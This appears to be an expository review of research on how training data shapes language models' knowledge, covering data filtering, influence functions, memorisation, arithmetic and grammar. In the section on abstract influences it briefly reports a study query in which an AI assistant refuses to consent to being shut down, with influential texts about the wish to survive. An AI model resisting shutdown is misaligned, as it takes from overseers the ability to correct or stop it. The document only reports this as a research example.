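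Earlier training could explain much of the accuracy that remained. The team replaced documents in only 500 steps of training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. A model that had partly learned a fact before those steps might need very little further text to get it right. The result is therefore not evidence that a model can learn a capital city without ever training on text that contains both names. Removing every document with either name may also make the model less likely to give that name as an answer to any question. This could happen with "Paris", for example, after 500 steps without it.

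*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests the same idea by filtering a whole Persian corpus and training an English model further on what remains. Before this training, the model scored 24.1% on the paper's "Non-Transfer" measure of factual recall. It scored 30.1% when the filter removed every sentence that named both entities in a fact, but only 24.4% when the filter removed every sentence that named the fact's subject. Removing a similar amount of other text made little difference.

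Sentences with only one of the names therefore seem to help, sometimes because adjacent sentences link the two names. For example, "Leonardo returned to Florence in 1500. A few years later he began the Mona Lisa" links the painter to the painting, but neither sentence names both. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered single sentences too, which may be one reason their models lost so few facts. They also cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who found that models recall some facts without any matching co-occurrence in the corpus. Christoph's team attributes this to a preference for common answers and to transfer from related facts. For example, a model could guess a person's native language from their birthplace.

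Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to remove facts from the training corpus by replacing the names of people, places and other entities with numbered placeholders, though about 10% to 13% of names remained. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text answered 34.7% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, while one trained on the anonymised text answered 3.9%.

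This drop is less informative than it looks, because the team anonymised the test questions too. "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" would become a question about an unnamed work, which nobody could answer from memory. When the models also received a passage containing the answer, the anonymised model scored 48.5% and the ordinary one 43.2%. The anonymised model also did about five points better on three tests of common sense. These gains suggest that a model can learn reading comprehension from a corpus that contains very few facts about named things. They don't prove that the model reasons better, because placeholders may make it easier to pick an answer out of a passage.

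Many exam questions don't concern a pair of names. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues searched each stretch of OLMo 2's training data with the question and its correct answer, once using BM25 and once using embeddings. After each search, they replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions the original model had learned in that stretch.

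| Model and test | Same data again | BM25's documents replaced | Embedding search's documents replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Replacing BM25's documents lowered accuracy more in every row, but removed only about a fifth to two thirds of the model's advantage over the baseline. The "same data again" column shows how much retraining alone can change the results. The team repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same documents in the same order, and the model still missed 10% to 22% of the questions it had learned the first time. They attribute this to random differences that arise when many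 processors share the work.

### Arithmetic and a competition problem

A model that had learned a general method for multiplication should multiply by 23 about as well as by 24. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) tested this on EleutherAI models trained on the Pile and found that accuracy depended heavily on how often the numbers appeared in the corpus. In some cases, the models were over 70 percentage points more accurate on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and so easier to multiply, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Biderman and colleagues later found a similar link in Pythia, though only in the larger models and late in training.

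OLMoTrace, the tool that matches a model's answers against its training data, provides a very different kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues used it on OLMo's correct solution to a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. One line of the solution calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10:

$$\binom{10}{4}=\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!}=210.$$

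The same line appears word for word in the post-training data.

It is tempting to conclude that the model copied its solution, but the problem itself shows how little this match explains. A player picks 4 numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws 4. The player wins a prize if at least two numbers match, and the grand prize if all four do. The task is to find the probability that someone who won a prize won the grand prize. There are 210 possible draws, and the number that win some prize is

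$$\binom{4}{2}\binom{6}{2}+\binom{4}{3}\binom{6}{1}+\binom{4}{4}=90+24+1=115.$$

The answer is 1/210 divided by 115/210, or 1/115. The 210 cancels, so the matching line isn't needed. The hard part is working out which cases to count.

Choosing 4 things from 10 is also a standard textbook exercise. The model may have memorised the result or applied a formula it had learned, and the match would look the same in both cases. Drawing from 37 numbers instead of 10 could distinguish the two, because the answer, 66,045 possible draws, is much less likely to be in the corpus. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the matching documents.

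The clearest evidence from retraining a fully open model comes from Bordt and Pawelczyk, who added practice problems to OLMo 2's training data. The model became much better at new problems whose solutions it couldn't have copied, but it still failed most of the ten-step problems, so any method it learned was unreliable.

### Influence on reasoning questions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared the texts that influence models' answers to factual and reasoning questions. They used EK-FAC to score a sample of five million pretraining documents for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions were simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of the line through two points.

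They then checked whether the same documents had high scores for different questions. If a model looked up each slope separately, we would expect little overlap. A document that gives the slope between (1, 2) and (3, 8) wouldn't help with another pair of points, but a page explaining that the slope is the change in height divided by the horizontal distance would help with both.

Documents' influence scores were positively correlated across reasoning questions of the same type, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions but rarely contained the answers to reasoning questions. Many of the top documents for reasoning questions gave a formula or code for solving that type of problem. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge.

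This is good evidence against the idea that the models look up finished answers, but it isn't conclusive. Kim and colleagues found that answers in the same format have similar gradients even when their subjects differ. Worked solutions to slope problems have much the same format, so format could explain part of the correlation. Retraining without the procedural documents would help settle this, but outsiders can't do that because the models aren't fully open.

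No one seems to have published a repeat on a fully open model, although the computation required is no longer a good reason not to. Calculating and compressing five million gradients would take about 340 processor-hours at the speed Heo and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Researchers could then remove the top-ranked documents for slope questions from a late stretch of training and see whether the model gets worse at slopes with unfamiliar numbers.

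### Do larger models use more abstract influences?

Grosse and colleagues suggested in 2023 that influential texts become more abstract as models grow. One of their queries was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts mostly shared short phrases with that answer but were otherwise largely unrelated. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were more often about related ideas, such as the wish to survive.

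The influence of a text also fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query. So a page that says "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" might do little to help a model produce his name when the prompt mentions the painting first, although a person who understood the sentence could use it in either direction.

Later work supports the trend only in part. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, as models and their training data grew, the top sentences for reflexives contained fewer reflexives and more related constructions. For facts, the trend may go the other way. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* summarises a result by Chang and colleagues that the gap between influential texts and texts that state the fact narrows as models grow. Both findings could be true, since a larger model can store more individual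 facts and also learn more general patterns. The original finding rests mainly on people reading lists of top texts for models that nobody outside the company can examine.

### Grammar without direct examples

Grammar is useful for studying generalisation because linguists can often identify which sentences are direct examples of a rule. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed those sentences from a corpus of Wikipedia text, one construction at a time, and trained models on the rest. The models still learned most of the constructions fairly well. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did the same with phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually comes before a plural. Models trained without any such phrases still accepted them because the corpus contained related constructions.

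Oba and colleagues (2024) added examples to the training data instead of removing them. They placed invented words in sentences that either showed a rule directly or gave only indirect evidence for it. Models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalise from the indirect ones. This suggests that models in the filtered-corpus studies may have relied on familiar words and on patterns the filters had not removed.

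How well a model handles reflexives depends heavily on which sentences researchers remove from its training data. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out sentences with words such as "himself", accuracy on reflexives fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Patil and colleagues' filter targets one rule about reflexives, so it leaves many ordinary sentences with reflexives that a model can learn from. The studies agree more than their main results suggest. A model can apply "himself" in a new sentence structure, but it can't learn to use the word from a corpus without it.

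*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, by Dai, Zhou and colleagues, uses influence functions to find out what the remaining evidence is. They trained five small models, with 67 million parameters each, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Their test has pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, for 15 constructions. Accuracy on a pair is either right or wrong, which gives no useful gradient, so they calculated influence on the loss

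$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\log p(\text{grammatical})-\log p(\text{ungrammatical}),$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The margin $m$ is positive when the model prefers the grammatical sentence. A pair with $m=0$ has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, and a pair with $m=4$ has a weight of about 0.02. The calculation therefore concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

For each construction, they discarded the direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential sentences that were left, about 2.5% of the corpus. Here are three of them, with the test sentences they support:

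| Test sentence (correct/incorrect) | Influential training sentence |
|---|---|
| A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate **themselves**/**itself** | Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves. |
| Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed **her**/**herself** | Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him. |
| Raymond is selling this **sketch**/**sketches** | It is not positioned to compete with those products. |

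The training sentence in the last row uses "those" with a plural noun, while the test uses "this" with a singular noun, but both follow the rule that the two words must agree in number.

The team then retrained the models without these sentences and tested them on new pairs. For every construction and model, accuracy fell more than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing those chosen by influence functions. Influence functions need to beat BM25 in this comparison, and here they did, but the baseline was rather weak because each BM25 search combined the vocabulary of hundreds of test sentences.

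Removing the influential sentences for one construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the other constructions. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than the random ones. But where the team could measure shared structure, the influential sentences met the structural conditions in the filters a median of 4.7 times as often. So the models seem to learn grammar partly from sentences with a related structure, even when the words are different.

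The direct examples stayed in the corpus during retraining, so the experiment shows that indirect evidence matters alongside them but doesn't show that it would be enough on its own. The team also reports that removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect ones, but this isn't a fair comparison because it chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence.

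The new test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used to find the influential sentences. Some of the largest drops were for constructions the models had barely learned, including one with an accuracy of 31%, well below chance. The team acknowledges that in these cases, removing the sentences may have changed how the model responds to a template rather than what it had learned about a rule.

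### Memorisation differs by task

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) used one measure to compare several tasks on fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a phrase from a question, such as "Mona Lisa", appears in the corpus together with a related phrase from its answer, such as "Leonardo". They then measured how closely the models' probabilities followed these counts, and called a close match distributional memorisation.

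In the Pythia models, the match was strongest for factual questions, and it became stronger on them as the models grew. Larger models also got better at translation and reasoning, but their output on those tasks became more novel relative to the corpus. This fits the other evidence on facts and reasoning. However, the measure is a correlation, and phrase counts suit facts but describe a method of solving equations poorly. A weak match on reasoning could therefore mean either that the model generalises or that the researchers counted the wrong thing.

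The role of counts can also change during training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) tests how models learn to link a word in speech with a separate symbol for the thing it refers to. At first, models were best at linking words and symbols that often appeared together, but later improvements followed these counts less closely. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had begun to use richer information. They may instead have already learned the common links, which left less room for the counts to matter.

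*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare entities. Its controlled experiments show that the composition of the training data determines which phases appear and when. The same phases occur in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. A model's reliance on shortcuts may therefore depend on its data as well as its size.

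### Do models only retrieve nearby text?

Some critics hold that language models don't reason and only retrieve training text close to the question, perhaps with a few words changed. Their strongest evidence comes from facts and arithmetic. Models answer best when the corpus often pairs the question with the answer, they do poorly with numbers that are rare in the corpus, and a training sentence may not help them if its parts come in the wrong order. Training on semantic duplicates of test questions also raises test scores, even when none of the questions are copied word for word.

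Behaviour that looks like understanding can resemble what simple word counts would predict. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines which verb tense OLMo 2 prefers with a given year. The model's preferences were closer to predictions from word counts in its training data than to random baselines. A critic can add that nobody has shown a model answering successfully when its corpus contained nothing similar, because a search can always miss a relevant text.

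The other side can point out that a model with a correct idea of time would also use the past tense with 1995, so we would expect agreement with the counts either way. It can also cite results that are hard to describe as retrieval of nearby text. Models accept grammatical constructions even when researchers remove the direct examples from the training corpora. OLMo 2 solved new arithmetic problems after practising on others. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the documents that influenced a model's response to a reasoning question usually didn't contain the answer.

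Together these results make it very implausible that models generally work by finding a passage and copying the answer, as the literal version of the retrieval view claims. But a more careful critic can count texts with the same structure or method as "nearby". The sentence about ESPN is then near the sentence about the patients, and a page on slopes is near every slope problem. This version is much harder to refute, because almost any success will resemble something in the corpus in some way. It is also a much weaker criticism, since a student who applies a textbook method to new numbers is doing the same thing.

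To make the disagreement testable, researchers have to choose a measure of closeness before looking at the results and show that it predicts when a model will fail. For facts, the number of documents containing both names works quite well. For grammar, shared vocabulary works badly and shared structure looks more promising. For reasoning, researchers would need a way to count texts that teach the same method in different words, which exact search can't do.
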